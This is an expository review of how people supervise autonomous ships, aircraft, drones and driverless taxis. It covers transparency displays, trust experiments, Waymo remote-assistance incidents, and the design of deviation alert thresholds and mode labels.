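| Decision | The planned track for the next three steps of six minutes each, the letters GW if the ship intended to give way, and its current and next actions, including speed |
| Analysis | The ship on a collision course in red, another relevant ship in orange, the type of encounter, the area the ship could manoeuvre in, and the factors behind its choice of a safe speed |
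| Sensor data | An identifier and type for every detected ship, and the condition of the sensors |

In their example, the ship is about to turn 12 degrees to starboard to avoid a ship approaching head-on. At 10 knots it covers one nautical mile in six minutes, so after that time it would be about 385 metres to the side of its original line. The screen shows the planned track for the next 18 minutes, so the supervisor can see the deviation well before it happens. The Army's three-level model puts predictions at the third level, but here even the simplest display includes them.

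The later displays help her check the decision. If the red ship is clearly moving away, the analysis is wrong. If the radar picture contains an echo without an identifier, the system may have missed a ship. Van de Merwe and colleagues did not expect her to need all of this at once and thought showing everything would probably overload her.

Van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, includes a controlled experiment with 34 navigators. Transparency affected their situation awareness and task performance but had no detectable effect on their mental workload. Van de Merwe concludes that transparency is an important prerequisite for safe and effective supervision, which implies that the effects were mostly beneficial. The workload result is some evidence that transparency does not overload operators, although 34 people are too few to rule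 out a small increase in workload.

Trust was not among the outcomes the thesis set out to study, and better understanding could have raised or lowered it.

Van de Merwe and colleagues prepared 70 traffic situations that varied in the type of encounter, the amount of traffic, the distance to land and how freely the ship could manoeuvre. They left out bad weather and technical failures, so an experiment using these situations can show whether navigators understand a working system, but not whether they would recognise when it has failed.

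### Trust during an avoiding turn

In *Experimental trust dynamics modelling in supervised autonomous ship navigation*, Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) measured trust among 26 seafarers, half of whom had more than eight years' experience. The seafarers watched a simulated ship heading east at 10.5 knots while another approached from its starboard side, heading north at 12 knots. The researchers told them that the first ship was autonomous, but an experienced operator steered it according to a script.

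The ship had to give way, and it avoided a collision in every run. It turned at the usual time in two runs, right in one and left in the other. Song and colleagues count the left turn as neglecting the regulations. In two more runs it turned right, either early or at the last feasible moment.

Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 at five stages of each run. Average trust rose slightly during routine sailing, fell when the ship chose its manoeuvre, stayed low during the turn and partly recovered afterwards. The fall, which Song and colleagues call sharp, was statistically significant but amounted to about a third of a point at most, since the five averages all lie between 3.62 and 3.94.

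Participants trusted the right turn at the usual time more than the left turn (p < 0.001). Both turns ended safely, so outcome bias can't explain the difference. Their trust seems well calibrated, because during the left turn another captain who relied on the regulations might have turned into the ship's path.

It is less clear whether the correct turn kept trust from falling. The way trust changed over the five stages did not differ significantly between the four manoeuvres (p = 0.725), so there is no good evidence that trust held steady during the correct one. However, participants gave all five ratings after the run. Someone who had just watched a left turn may have given a lower rating even for "initial" trust, which would spread the manoeuvre's effect over every stage and hide any difference in how trust changed.

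Song and colleagues also conclude that turning too early or too late reduces trust, but the only significant difference they report between manoeuvres is between left and right turns. Lower trust after an early turn would be odd, because under the regulations a ship that must give way should act early. Perhaps the seafarers doubted that the ship needed to turn yet.

Experience may also have mattered. Participants with less than five years at sea kept a fairly high and stable level of trust, while the trust of those with more than eight years started lower and gradually declined. But the less experienced group contained only five people. None of the participants could intervene, and Song and colleagues did not vary how much the ship showed about its reasons. Van de Merwe did vary the display but did not study trust, so neither research group tested how showing the ship's reasons affects trust.

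### An automated pilot that steers around enemy ships

*Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, by Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues at Georgia Tech, compared an aircraft that avoids hazards by itself with one that relies on a person to do it. The 28 participants, aged 19 to 35, each acted as a non-pilot crew member in a flight simulator and searched a coastline for armed enemy ships hidden among fishing boats and cargo ships. The aircraft had to come close enough to identify each ship, but an enemy ship could damage it if it flew inside the circle drawn around that ship on the map.

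With the Waypoint behaviour, the automated pilot flew a search pattern that participants knew in advance. If the pattern led into an enemy circle, they had to set a different waypoint. With the Collision Avoidance behaviour, the automated pilot planned its own way around the circles and used control barrier functions as a safeguard.

A control barrier function is a number h that is positive while the aircraft is outside the circle, zero on its edge and negative inside. The safeguard allows only commands that satisfy:

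dh/dt ≥ −α(h), where α(0) = 0

The closer the aircraft is to the circle, the more slowly it may approach. For example, if h is the distance to the edge in metres, the speed limit α(h) might be 0.02h metres per second. At 5,000 metres, the aircraft may close at up to 100 metres per second. At 1,000 metres the limit is 20, and at the edge it is zero, so the aircraft has to turn until it is flying alongside the circle. The software chooses the permitted command closest to what the route calls for, so the deviation at any moment is no larger than the safeguard requires.

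With few enemy ships, participants took almost no damage under either behaviour. With more and faster ships, damage rose under Waypoint but stayed low for most participants under Collision Avoidance. Missions took longer with Collision Avoidance. Agbeyibor and colleagues combined damage and time, weighted equally, into a score from 0 to 1. By that measure, the reduction in damage outweighed the delay, though a crew short of time might weight the two differently. Results also varied less between participants with Collision Avoidance. In the busy scenario, the middle half of the scores spanned 0.057, compared with 0.163 with Waypoint.

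The safeguard sometimes failed because several circles overlapped or moved together, and no command could satisfy the condition for all of them. The automated pilot then flew into a circle without giving a warning. Participants who did not reroute it by hand took damage, and five of the extreme damage scores came from these failures.

In these cases, the lack of a deviation signalled a fault. An aircraft flying straight at an enemy ship was behaving normally under Waypoint, and the participant was supposed to steer it away. Under Collision Avoidance, the same straight line could mean that the safeguard had stopped working. A supervisor could interpret the movement correctly only if she knew which behaviour was active and expected a turn by a certain point. The crew of flight 1951 had a similar difficulty when their engines failed to speed up.

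Agbeyibor and colleagues attribute the missed failures to over-reliance, which may be right, but the failures were also rare and silent, and participants were busy identifying ships. Participants looked at their control station about as much under either behaviour, so the eye tracking gives no sign that they had stopped monitoring. However, they also identified ships at that station, so looking at it doesn't prove that they were checking the flight path.

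The situation awareness results are hard to use because the test questions differed. In the busy scenario, 70.3% of participants passed with Waypoint and 44.4% with Collision Avoidance. But participants had to say how many red targets had appeared with Waypoint, and which quarter of the search area had the fewest ships with Collision Avoidance. One question may have been harder. The questions also varied in the quiet scenario, where there was no difference in results.

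The evidence on trust comes from a questionnaire and an interview after the last scenario, so the effects of the two behaviours on trust can't be separated. Participants who had experienced a failure reported that their trust fell. Most would have let the automated pilot handle general navigation in real life but were reluctant to let it fly precisely near enemy ships. This distinction is sensible because the failures happened near enemy ships. Agbeyibor and colleagues call it appropriate calibration, but they had no ratings from before the failures for comparison.

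Some participants complained about deviations that were partly a product of the display. The map drew a straight line to the next waypoint, but the aircraft needed a wide curve to turn, so several participants thought it was slow to follow commands. Agbeyibor and colleagues suggest drawing the curve instead, so that the same flight would appear to follow the command. A few participants also kept overriding the search pattern because they preferred their own.

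### What remote staff do for driverless taxis

The participant in the simulator had one aircraft to watch, but remote staff for driverless taxis generally don't watch each car. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's remote assistance agents do not continuously monitor any vehicle or group of vehicles. The car's software requests information, an agent answers, and the software uses or rejects the advice.

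In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The cars provided more than 400,000 rides a week. That is about 34 rides an hour per agent, so an agent who tried to check every ride would have less than two minutes for each.

About half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and the other half in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only the US-based Event Response Team, which handles crashes and other safety incidents, could move a stopped vehicle. "Advice" therefore describes most of the remote work, but apparently not all of it.

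Other companies use similar arrangements. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey that its specialists answer a truck's requests in unusual situations, such as a road closure, but can't drive it. If nobody answers, the truck is supposed to make itself safe, for example by pulling off the freeway. May Mobility told the senator that its agents can approve driving choices outside a vehicle's pre-approved behaviour. This resembles RoboLeader's arrangement, except that the vehicle's software can still reject, change or delay the agent's suggestions.

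Software that rejects dangerous advice would protect the car much as the interlocking protects trains from an unsafe route. All seven companies that Senator Markey questioned claimed to have this protection. His office argues that a National Transportation Safety Board investigation of an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on the claim. The office had an interest in showing a problem because Markey was preparing legislation on remote assistance, but the companies also had an interest in denying it.

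### Cars that loop, stop or fail to turn away

The case closest to an ordinary path deviation happened on a trip to the airport in Phoenix. Delfi's *Amerikā pasažieris nevar izkļūt no apjukuša bezpilota taksometra*, a January 2025 Latvian report that draws on CNN, describes how a Waymo car circled a car park about eight times with its passenger, Mike Johns, inside. A Waymo employee contacted him through the car's audio system because the company had received an alert about a possible routing problem. She told him that staff could not control the car and that he would have to use the app, but later said they were trying to stop it. Waymo eventually stopped it remotely.

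The alert shows that Waymo can detect some strange routes without a passenger's complaint. But it did not give the employee an immediate way to correct the route, and the car kept going for several circuits while she and the passenger both knew something was wrong.

Other driverless taxis have repeated the same odd behaviour in one place. BGR's *Driverless Waymo Taxis Are Bugging Out In Atlanta*, published in May 2026, describes cars circling a cul-de-sac. When residents put up a sign to slow traffic, a dozen or more cars backed up there. FOX 11's *Rogue Waymo causing traffic jams in Culver City* reported in March 2026 that cars in the California city repeatedly stopped while trying to turn right at one junction. The cause was unknown, but some drivers blamed the cars and others thought recent changes to the road might be responsible.

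Stopping can also be a reasonable precaution that becomes a problem when many cars do it at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars could cross junctions without working traffic lights but sometimes checked with remote staff first. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Driverless Robotaxis Still Need A Lot Of Human Assistance* quotes the company's explanation that a "concentrated spike" of requests created a backlog, which left cars blocking traffic. Each request may have been sensible, but it was a mistake to rely on a few people to answer so many at once.

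Some of the more dangerous cases involved cars that failed to change course. In May 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles because they might drive onto flooded roads. BGR reports that one empty car tried to cross such a road and ended up in a creek. In November, the company recalled its fleet again over closed freeway lanes. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that the recall filing lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury.

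Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes a Waymo car on a California freeway that tried to drive past a rolling road block, in which police cars weave across all the lanes to hold traffic back. Waymo then suspended freeway driving across the country, after California had already banned it from the state's freeways.

These cases expose a weakness in supervision by request. A car's software may request help when it detects a closed lane but can't determine how to proceed. If it misses the closure, there is no obvious trigger for a request, and the car might even appear on a map to be following its route perfectly. The agent may then learn of the error only from the police, a passenger or a separate alert.

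### Passengers, residents and remote staff

Most of the recorded reactions come from people who were not supervising the cars. Delfi reports that Johns felt dizzy by about the fourth circuit and was stunned and dissatisfied. He still caught his flight, and Waymo put the delay at five minutes. He had used a driverless taxi before and had wanted to give the service another chance.

Residents in Atlanta complained that driverless taxis were speeding and said they had almost lost pets to them. These residents had not chosen to use the service and gained nothing from a successful ride, so their anger is evidence about perceived danger and nuisance rather than about reliance.

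None of these accounts reports how much remote agents trusted the cars before or after an incident. Passengers' reactions are not a good substitute, because agents see a different sample of the cars' behaviour. Suppose that 1,000 rides produce 20 requests, and that the car's own proposal is wrong in five of them. In two other rides, the car makes an error without sending a request. The cars have then handled 993 rides, or 99.3%, without needing correction. An agent who sees only the requests finds the car right 15 times out of 20, or 75%.

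Both figures are accurate, but they measure different things. She should use the 75% when she decides how carefully to check a proposal. If she applied it to the whole fleet, she would trust the cars too little. The two silent errors also don't appear in her requests, so she can't use the requests to judge whether the cars ask for help when they need it. Someone would have to show her those cases separately.

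### Time, cost and what the supervisor can check

People who supervise ships, aircraft and driverless taxis differ in how long they have to judge a manoeuvre, what harm a mistaken intervention could do and what they can check before acting.

| | Ship | Aircraft in the simulator | Driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Usually minutes | Perhaps less than a minute near an enemy ship | Too little in a sudden hazard, but much more once the car has stopped safely |
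| Cost of a wrong intervention | A return to a collision course, or a turn that other ships do not expect | Damage if she cancels a good detour, or lost time if she adds a needless one | Blocked traffic after a needless stop, or danger if the car accepts bad advice |
| What she can check | The planned track and the other ships' movements against the regulations | The planned route against the circles on the map, but not whether the safeguard still works | The situation described in the request, often without having watched what led to it |

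In Song and colleagues' scenario, the two ships approached each other at about 16 knots. If they were four miles apart on a collision course, they would meet in 15 minutes, which leaves time to compare the planned turn with the radar picture and the regulations. An aircraft flying at 100 metres per second towards a circle three kilometres away would reach it in 30 seconds, and an operator who is also identifying ships may spend most of that time on the ships.

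A taxi at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 14 metres every second. Waymo gives the median one-way delay to its remote staff as about 150 milliseconds in the United States and 250 milliseconds abroad, during which the taxi would travel 2.1 or 3.5 metres. If a staff member needs five seconds to understand the scene, the taxi will travel about 70 metres in that time. Remote staff therefore can't be the main protection against hitting a pedestrian who steps into the road, however fast the network is.

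A driverless taxi can stop to give its agent more time, which an aircraft's supervisor can't get in the same way. But a stopped car still affects other people. BGR describes a Waymo car in Austin that blocked an ambulance on its way to a fatal shooting, then eventually moved into a car park. An agent's decision to delay her answer and check more carefully may be right on an empty street but wrong when the car is blocking an ambulance.

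When a ship correctly turns on its own to avoid another vessel, cancelling the turn can be worse than never having started it. The other crew may have seen the ship begin to give way and be relying on it to finish, and there is less distance left for a second attempt. A navigator who distrusts an unexpected turn therefore has good reason to look for another vessel before she takes control. If none appears on the radar or to a lookout, she has more reason to suspect a fault than the turn alone gave her.

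## When a display should alert the supervisor to a deviation

A navigator who supervises one ship can look for another vessel that might explain an unexpected turn, but a supervisor with 20 drones may not notice when one of them turns. Conformance monitoring software can compare each drone's actual movement with its plan and alert her when they differ. If it alerts her to every small deviation, she will waste time on drones that are flying normally and may start to ignore the alerts, but if it waits for a large deviation, she may have too little time to act.

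### From the plan to an alert

Reynolds and Hansman (2003), in *Investigating Conformance Monitoring Issues in Air Traffic Control Using Fault Detection Approaches*, adapted methods that engineers use to detect faults in machines. They wrote about air traffic controllers, who have to know whether each aircraft is following its assigned route, but similar steps would work for drones:

1. Predict the vehicle's expected state, such as its position and heading, from the plan and a model of how it moves.
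2. Measure the difference between the expected state and the observed one.
3. Compare the difference with a threshold.
4. Alert the supervisor if the difference stays above the threshold for long enough.

The last step filters out brief errors, such as a single bad position reading. Reynolds and Hansman describe a related method that adds up the deviation over time, so a small but lasting deviation can count as much as a large but brief one. Software can also track whether the deviation is growing or shrinking, which shows whether the aircraft is still drifting off its path or already returning to it.

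Position alone can be slow to reveal a departure. Reynolds and Hansman (2002), in *Conformance Monitoring Approaches in Current and Future Air Traffic Control Environments*, combine several measurements into one score:

score = (1/n) × Σ (|observed − expected| ÷ normal limit)

Here n is the number of measurements, and the normal limit is set so that an aircraft on its route stays within it 95% of the time. A score above 1 triggers an alert. Suppose an aircraft is 0.3 miles to the side of its route, with a limit of 0.5 miles, and its heading is 10 degrees off, with a limit of 5 degrees. The ratios are 0.6 and 2, which average 1.3, so the software issues an alert that position alone would not have triggered.

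In one simulation, an aircraft flying at 300 knots missed a planned turn. With position alone, the score passed 1 after 23 seconds, when the aircraft had flown about 3.5 kilometres too far. Adding the aircraft's direction of travel cut this to 8 seconds, and also adding its bank angle cut it to 4. Combining position with the direction the autopilot was aiming for took at most a second, but this works best when the software knows exactly when the turn should begin.

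Using more measurements can also cause more false alarms. When the simulated aircraft turned a minute late, its bank angle differed from the prediction twice, first when it failed to bank on time and again when it banked late. A display that relied heavily on bank angle could therefore alert the supervisor just as the aircraft was correcting the deviation.

Conformance monitoring also needs a correct position and an up-to-date plan. The Royal Majesty's off-track alarm never sounded because the ship's estimated position was wrong. An outdated plan can cause false alarms. If Drone 4 replans its route around a crane but the software still uses the old route, it will report a sensible detour as a deviation. Canadian controllers could enter a new clearance quickly through menus, and Reynolds and Hansman point out that this made the stored clearance more likely to match what the crew had been told.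 But if the software automatically replaces the old route with a drone's new one, it will not report a deviation when the drone follows a bad route from a faulty planner. The supervisor therefore needs a separate notice when a vehicle changes its own plan.

After an alert, the software can also test what else the vehicle might be doing. Reynolds and Hansman compared the late-turning aircraft's movement with several possible routes, including flying straight on and skipping a waypoint, and ruled out the routes that fit poorly. A supervisor could use this method to learn that a drone is probably taking a shortcut, but not whether the shortcut is safe.

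### A worked example with 20 drones

Suppose software checks the sideways position of each of 20 drones once a minute, or 1,200 checks an hour. Wind and sensor error cause deviations that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 metres. On average, one drone in the fleet truly departs from its plan every two hours, and the software always detects it. The table compares two thresholds.

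| | 15-metre threshold | 20-metre threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a normal drone exceeds it at one check | 0.27% | 0.0063% |
| False alerts per hour | 3.2 | 0.08 |
| True alerts per hour | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 13% | 87% |
| Time for a drone drifting at 0.5 metres per second to reach it | 30 seconds | 40 seconds |

Raising the threshold by 5 metres removes almost all the false alerts because large errors are so rare in a normal distribution. It also delays alerts to departures by 10 seconds on average. With checks a minute apart, the delay is a minute for one departure in six and zero for the rest.

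The supervisor could check three false alerts an hour without losing much time. The greater danger is that after a long series of false alerts, she will respond slowly to a real one. With the lower threshold, she would be right to expect that any given alert is probably false, but she should still look at the drone.

She could instead keep the 15-metre threshold and require two consecutive checks to exceed it. The chance of two false readings in a row is 0.27% × 0.27%, which gives one false alert about every 114 hours. But this rule delays every true alert by a minute, during which the drone drifts another 30 metres. With checks every few seconds, the delay would be only a few seconds.

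These calculations assume that the checks are independent. In practice, a steady wind may push a drone to one side for several minutes, so false alerts would come in clusters. The average number of readings above 15 metres would stay the same, but requiring two in a row would help much less. If half of the false readings were followed by another, the two-in-a-row rule would still produce about 1.6 false alerts an hour. The rate at 20 metres also depends heavily on the assumption that errors are normally distributed, because it is so small that a few unusually large errors would greatly increase it. A designer should therefore measure how far drones actually stray on normal flights before choosing a threshold.

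### False alarms and misses

An alert threshold that is too low causes false alarms, and one that is too high causes misses. Researchers distinguish two ways people depend on an alerting system. Compliance is acting on an alert as if it were correct, and reliance, in this narrower sense, is leaving the monitored system alone while there is no alert. In theory, false alarms reduce only compliance, and misses reduce only reliance.

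Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested 32 students. Each used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while monitoring a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, and had to press a key when the gauge went outside its permitted range. These failures occurred in half of the 80 half-minute trials. One group had no aid, and the other three heard voice alerts from an automated aid. For one of these groups the aid was always right, for another it gave 32 false alarms but never missed a failure, and for the third it missed 32 of the 40 failures but never gave a false alarm. The researchers told students which kind of error to expect.

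| Aid | Ability to tell failures from normal readings (d′, higher is better) | Time to respond to a true alert | Agreement with the aid when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | – | – |
| Always right | 3.20 | 0.41 seconds | – |
| False alarms | 2.04 | 1.69 seconds | 35% |
| Misses | 2.61 | 0.37 seconds | 5% |

False alarms reduced compliance, as expected. Students still agreed with 93% of the true alerts, but they took about four times as long to respond, probably because they checked the gauge first. This was sensible, since only 40 of their 72 alerts were real. Misses did not slow responses to alerts, because the aid that missed events gave no false alarms.

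More surprisingly, false alarms also seemed to reduce reliance. The false-alarm aid never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge until they heard an alert. Yet even in trials without an alert, they kept the joystick target centred less accurately than students with the perfect aid, which suggests they were checking the gauge anyway. Over all trials, the average tracking error before any failure or alert was 243 with false alarms and 182 with misses, a difference that was not significant. The groups with a perfect aid and no aid had averages of 98 and 131, but the report seems to have swapped the two figures.

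Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that they lower trust in the whole aid. Students may instead have looked at the gauge in advance so they could judge the next alert faster. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it measured behaviour but not trust. *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), a doctoral dissertation, argues that false alarms reduce compliance by reducing trust.

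Some support comes from eye tracking. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues compared similar aids in a drone simulator. Dixon and colleagues report that frequent false alarms made participants look more at the gauges and less at their other tasks, but the experiment was too small for a firm conclusion. Results for misses are less consistent, since another experiment found that they slightly reduced compliance too.

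Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms are more harmful than misses. Students with the false-alarm aid detected failures less accurately than those with no aid, so a poor alert can be worse than none. But a miss in the experiment affected only one trial, and the students could still find the failure on the gauge. A supervisor of 20 drones may have no practical way to find a missed deviation in time, which could lead to a collision. Failures also occurred in half of the trials, whereas the worked example has one true departure in every 2,400 checks. With the 15-metre threshold, only 13% of alerts are real, compared with 56% in the experiment, so supervisors might respond even more slowly than the students did.

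### When one delay causes another

A vehicle can be on its path but behind schedule. Whether this deserves an alert depends on how much spare time remains before later tasks. If no new delay occurs:

delay at the next task = delay now − spare time, but never less than zero

Suppose Drone 4 is scheduled to photograph site A at 10:10, site B at 10:20 and site C at 10:30. It has three spare minutes on the way to B and one on the way to C. If it reaches A five minutes late, it will be two minutes late at B and one minute late at C. It will also need the supervisor's attention at B at 10:22, when Drone 2 is due to land. She would not learn about the later delays or the overlap with Drone 2's landing from an alert about A alone. If Drone 4 were only two minutes late at A, she wouldn't need an alert, because the spare time on the way to B would absorb the delay.

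In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell studied such problems with 12 people recruited for their drone, military or flying experience. Each supervised four simulated drones that had to attack targets within fixed time windows. Participants could ask to postpone an attack. A request made 15 minutes ahead was almost certain to succeed, and one made at the last moment was certain to fail. But postponing one target could make the drone late for others.

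Cummings, Brzezinski and Lee, in *The Impact of Intelligent Aiding for Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Schedule Management*, compare two of the four displays from this experiment. One was a plain timeline of each drone's next 15 minutes. The other also highlighted periods when at least two drones would need the operator at once, and recommended which target to postpone. People performed similarly with both displays when the mission changed seven times, but when it changed 13 times, those with the recommendations performed significantly worse (p = 0.027).

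*Global vs. local decision support for multiple independent UAV schedule management* (Cummings and Brzezinski, 2010) reports that people supervising multiple drones requested more than twice as many delays when they had automated recommendations as those without automated support. They neglected the drones' immediate tasks while they tried to fix the future schedule. The recommendations seem to have drawn too much attention to problems that might never occur. The display did not show that the software's predictions were less certain 15 minutes ahead than five, or whether postponing a target would create a new conflict or a late arrival.

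Cummings and her colleagues then replaced the strong highlighting with dashed outlines and added a small diagram for each drone. Triangles on the diagram represented late arrivals and conflicts, and grew with the number of targets affected. An operator could select a target to preview the effects of postponing it. The local version showed the effects only on that target's drone, while the broader version showed them on all four drones. Fifteen new participants used the local version, the broader version or just the timeline.

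People with the local preview performed better than those with only the timeline (p = 0.009) or the broader preview (p = 0.004). The broader preview had no detectable benefit over the timeline, although it contained more of the relevant information. Cummings and colleagues suggest that people struggled to combine changes across four diagrams. People with the broader preview switched options on and off 18.2 times on average, compared with 8.7 for those with the local preview. The local preview could hide a conflict with another drone, but it probably made a reasonable decision easy to find.

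Only about five people used each display, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The local group also had better situation awareness, but Cummings and Brzezinski calculated this partly from missed targets and completed changes of plan, so it partly reflects performance. People who requested more delays tended to have lower performance scores, partly because the scores included a penalty for excessive requests. The advantage of the local preview remained after the researchers adjusted for the number of requests.

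The best performers concentrated on late arrivals, which meant a missed target unless someone acted, rather than on conflicts, which only meant a busy period. This is a good reason to give a stronger alert for a predicted late arrival than for a possible conflict. But people did better with the original local version of the diagram than with a simpler one that showed only late arrivals, so information about conflicts seems worth keeping, though less prominently.

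None of these comparisons measured trust. They show that a schedule aid can make people perform worse even when they accept that the problem it highlights is real.

### Fixed thresholds

A fixed threshold is easiest for a supervisor to learn and works well when vehicles have plenty of room and their normal errors are similar. The US air traffic systems that Reynolds and Hansman reviewed in 2003 used fixed tables of thresholds. The figures below are for straight, level flight, in nautical miles and feet.

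| System | Sideways | Ahead or behind | Above or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host Computer System, which processed radar data | 4 to 10 miles, depending on altitude | 4 to 10 miles | 200 or 500 feet |
| User Request Evaluation Tool, which predicted conflicts, for aircraft with area navigation | 2.5 miles | 1.5 miles | 300 feet |
| The same tool, for aircraft without it | 3.5 miles | 2.5 miles | 300 feet |

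The thresholds were tighter vertically because airliners hold an altitude more precisely than a path over the ground. Both systems allowed larger sideways deviations near turns, where the curve varies between aircraft. A drone operator could likewise have one limit for straight lines and another for turns, if she knew when each applied.

A designer might also set the alert threshold at the deviation where people start losing confidence, although that may not be the point where the deviation becomes dangerous. In Trujillo's small experiment, people lost confidence only at the largest deviations.

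### Thresholds that depend on hazards

Near an obstacle, the threshold should depend on how much time the supervisor needs. For a drone drifting steadily towards a hazard, a simple version is:

threshold = distance from the planned line to the hazard − drift speed × (time between checks + response time)

Suppose a crane stands 40 metres to the side of Drone 4's line. The drone could drift at 0.5 metres per second, the software checks its position every 10 seconds, and the supervisor and drone together need 20 seconds to respond. The alert threshold should be no more than 40 − 0.5 × 30 = 25 metres. If checks were a minute apart, the threshold would have to be zero, because the drone could drift 30 metres between checks and another 10 during the response.

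If the crane were only 20 metres from the line, the threshold would be 5 metres even with the faster checks. With the normal error from the worked example, about one check in six would then cause a false alert, or roughly one alert a minute from that drone alone. Changing the threshold can't solve this, so the operator needs a route further from the crane, a drone that follows its line more closely, or automatic avoidance that works without her input.

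Controllers used the Precision Runway Monitor for aircraft approaching parallel runways as little as 3,400 feet apart. A forbidden zone lay between the two approach paths, generally starting 700 feet from each. The system gave a caution when it predicted that an aircraft would enter the zone within 10 seconds, and a warning when the aircraft entered it. To set the alert thresholds, the system's designers recorded more than 4,000 approaches to learn how far aircraft normally strayed. They then simulated the delays from the radar, controller, radio and pilot, and looked for settings that kept the collision risk to at most 4 in 100 million for each pair of approaches. Reynolds and Hansman found no comparable published analysis for the thresholds of the other systems they reviewed.

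Alert thresholds that change with the surroundings can seem inconsistent to a supervisor, who might get an alert when a drone is 26 metres off its line near a crane but none for the same deviation over an open field. Rail signallers had a similar difficulty with automatic route setting, whose decisions depended on how late each train was. Drawing the current limit on the map would let the drone supervisor see why the two cases differ. Changing thresholds also depend on data about where the hazards are, so a fixed limit is safer as a backup when that data may be incomplete.

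### Continuous display without alerts

If software can't predict the vehicle's path well enough, it may be better to show the movement continuously and let the supervisor judge whether the vehicle is deviating. The Host Computer System did not check altitude while an aircraft was climbing or descending. Reynolds and Hansman attribute this to uncertainty about the path, because two aircraft with the same instruction can climb at very different rates. A tight threshold would have produced many false alarms, and one wide enough to avoid them might have detected few deviations.

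Continuous display also suits a supervisor who is already watching one or two slow vehicles and has time to act. It is a poor choice for someone supervising 20 drones, because she can give each one at most three seconds a minute if she divides her time equally. A drone that starts drifting at 0.5 metres per second just after she looks away will be almost 30 metres off its line before she sees it again.

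## What a display should show about a deviation

Once an alert has drawn the supervisor's attention to Drone 4, she needs to know how far it is from its planned path, which mode it is in, why it deviated and what it will do next, so that she can decide whether to intervene. A display can help with each of these, but each item on it takes time to read and can mislead her.

### How far is it from the plan?

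A short tag beside the drone's dot on the map, such as "30 m left, 10 s late", works at any map scale and takes a second or two to read. A corridor around the planned route, as wide as the tolerance, is the more obvious element, but it is hard to read on a map that covers a large area. If a map 1,000 pixels wide covers 10 kilometres, each pixel represents 10 metres. A drone 30 metres off its line is then three pixels away from it, and the edge of a corridor that allows 20 metres either side is two pixels away. The operator could zoom in, but would lose sight of the other drones.

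Twenty such tags would clutter the map, so it makes sense to show them only for drones outside their tolerance. The operator can then use a list to see where to look first. *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, by Brandt, Lachter and colleagues, describes a NASA ground station from which one person follows up to 30 airliners. Its alerts cover aircraft that leave their path, among other problems. Red means someone must act at once, amber means the problem can wait, and green means the alert is only for information. The alerts also show whether the operator or someone else, such as the pilot, must deal with a problem. The colours represent urgency, which is a better guide than distance to where the operator should look first.

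The station also announced alerts aloud. The six people who tried it rated the announcements 7.2 out of 9 for usefulness, but the announcements played while they or the pilots on the radio were speaking. Spoken alerts reach an operator who is looking elsewhere, but they interrupt whatever she is listening to.

A corridor or tag misleads the operator when the displayed position is wrong, as it was on the Royal Majesty. A circle around the ship's dot could show how uncertain the position is, and grow while the receiver has no satellite data. At the ship's average drift of about half a mile per hour, the circle would have had a radius of about 6 miles after 12 hours. But the software can enlarge the circle only if it detects the loss of data. The ship's autopilot did not detect it, so it would have kept the circle small and made the position look more accurate than it was.

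### Which mode is it in?

The operator needs to see the mode as a word beside the drone, ideally with the time and origin of the last change, such as "RETURN, automatic, 12 s ago". The origin matters because airline pilots most often missed the mode changes they had not expected. A label is quick to read, but she has to look at it. A sound would catch her attention, though with 20 drones it should probably be reserved for changes she did not command.

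Designers can find some misleading labels before anyone uses the system. Suppose Drone 4 has three modes. In route mode it follows its route, in hold mode it hovers, and in return mode it flies home. Pause switches it from route to hold, and Resume switches it back. After two minutes in hold, it switches to return by itself to save its battery, and then it ignores Resume. Hold and return have the same label, SAFE, so an operator can't tell from the label whether Resume will work.

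An analyst can draw the drone's behaviour as a state diagram, with a circle for each mode and an arrow for each event that changes it. She draws a second diagram for what the supervisor knows. This one has only two circles, "on route" and "waiting", because the supervisor has seen only two labels. The analyst then runs the diagrams together, applying each event to both:

| Event | Drone's mode | Label | Supervisor's belief |
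|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Route | ROUTE | On route |
| She presses Pause | Hold | SAFE | Waiting |
| Two minutes pass | Return | SAFE | Waiting |
| She presses Resume | Return | SAFE | On route |

The confusion begins in the third row, but nothing on the screen shows it. If the drone climbs to a safe height before flying home, its dot stays still on a flat map. The operator presses Resume, expects the drone to rejoin its route, and sees it leave in another direction. This looks like a fault, although the drone is working as designed.

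The general test is to try each command in every pair of modes that look alike and compare the results. Here, Resume switches a drone from hold to ROUTE but from return to SAFE, so nobody can predict its effect from the label the two modes share. Training her in the two-minute rule would help only if she remembered when each drone had paused. Separate labels for hold and return would be a simpler solution. The designers could instead make Resume work in both modes, but a shared label would still hide that the drone is about to fly home.

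Real systems have too many possible sequences of events to check by hand. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, used software that tries every sequence and reports any in which the machine's behaviour differs from what the operator's mental model predicts. He cites Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann, who had described an autopilot then in use whose operators could not accurately predict the effects of some of their actions.

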